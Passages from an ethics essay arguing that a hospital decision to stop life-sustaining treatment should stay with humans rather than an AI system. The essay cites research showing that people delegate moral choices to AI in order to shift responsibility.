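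The decision to stop treatment fits the Non-Delegable Core much better than approving a drug does, because it is irreversible, concerns the woman's right to life and requires moral judgement. Susienka would also want a human to make it, even if the machine would reach the same verdict, out of respect for the woman's dignity. Li and colleagues' test might allow delegation, however, because experienced doctors may understand such cases well enough to judge a recommendation and the reasons for it. The tests conflict here because Li and colleagues were asking when researchers can delegate safely, which doesn't settle whether a hospital may delegate a decision about somebody's life. If the doctors are that competent, they can usually reach a good verdict themselves, so little is probably lost by leaving the decision to them.

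If the husband is right, each extra day of treatment forces on the patient something she would have refused, and nobody can undo that, just as nobody can undo the decision to stop. So the hospital's ability to stop later doesn't justify letting the machine make even the decision to continue.

If the woman had left clear written instructions to stop treatment in this situation, the decision would take much less judgement, and the argument that no rule could settle it would be much weaker. The hospital should still have somebody confirm that the instructions are hers and that they cover what has happened, because this takes little time and a mistake would kill her.

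The people at the bedside are not the right people to decide how much to leave to the machine. In two experiments with 5,639 participants, Hüholt and Szech found that people facing a real moral decision delegated it significantly more often when they could give it to an AI than when they could give it to another person. People wanted to shift responsibility, and seem to have adjusted their beliefs about the AI's ability in a self-serving way. The experiments were not about life support, but an exhausted doctor may have an even stronger motive to believe that the machine knows best. Before such a patient arrives, the hospital should therefore decide what the machine may settle. It should also have people who won't face the decision assess how good the machine is.
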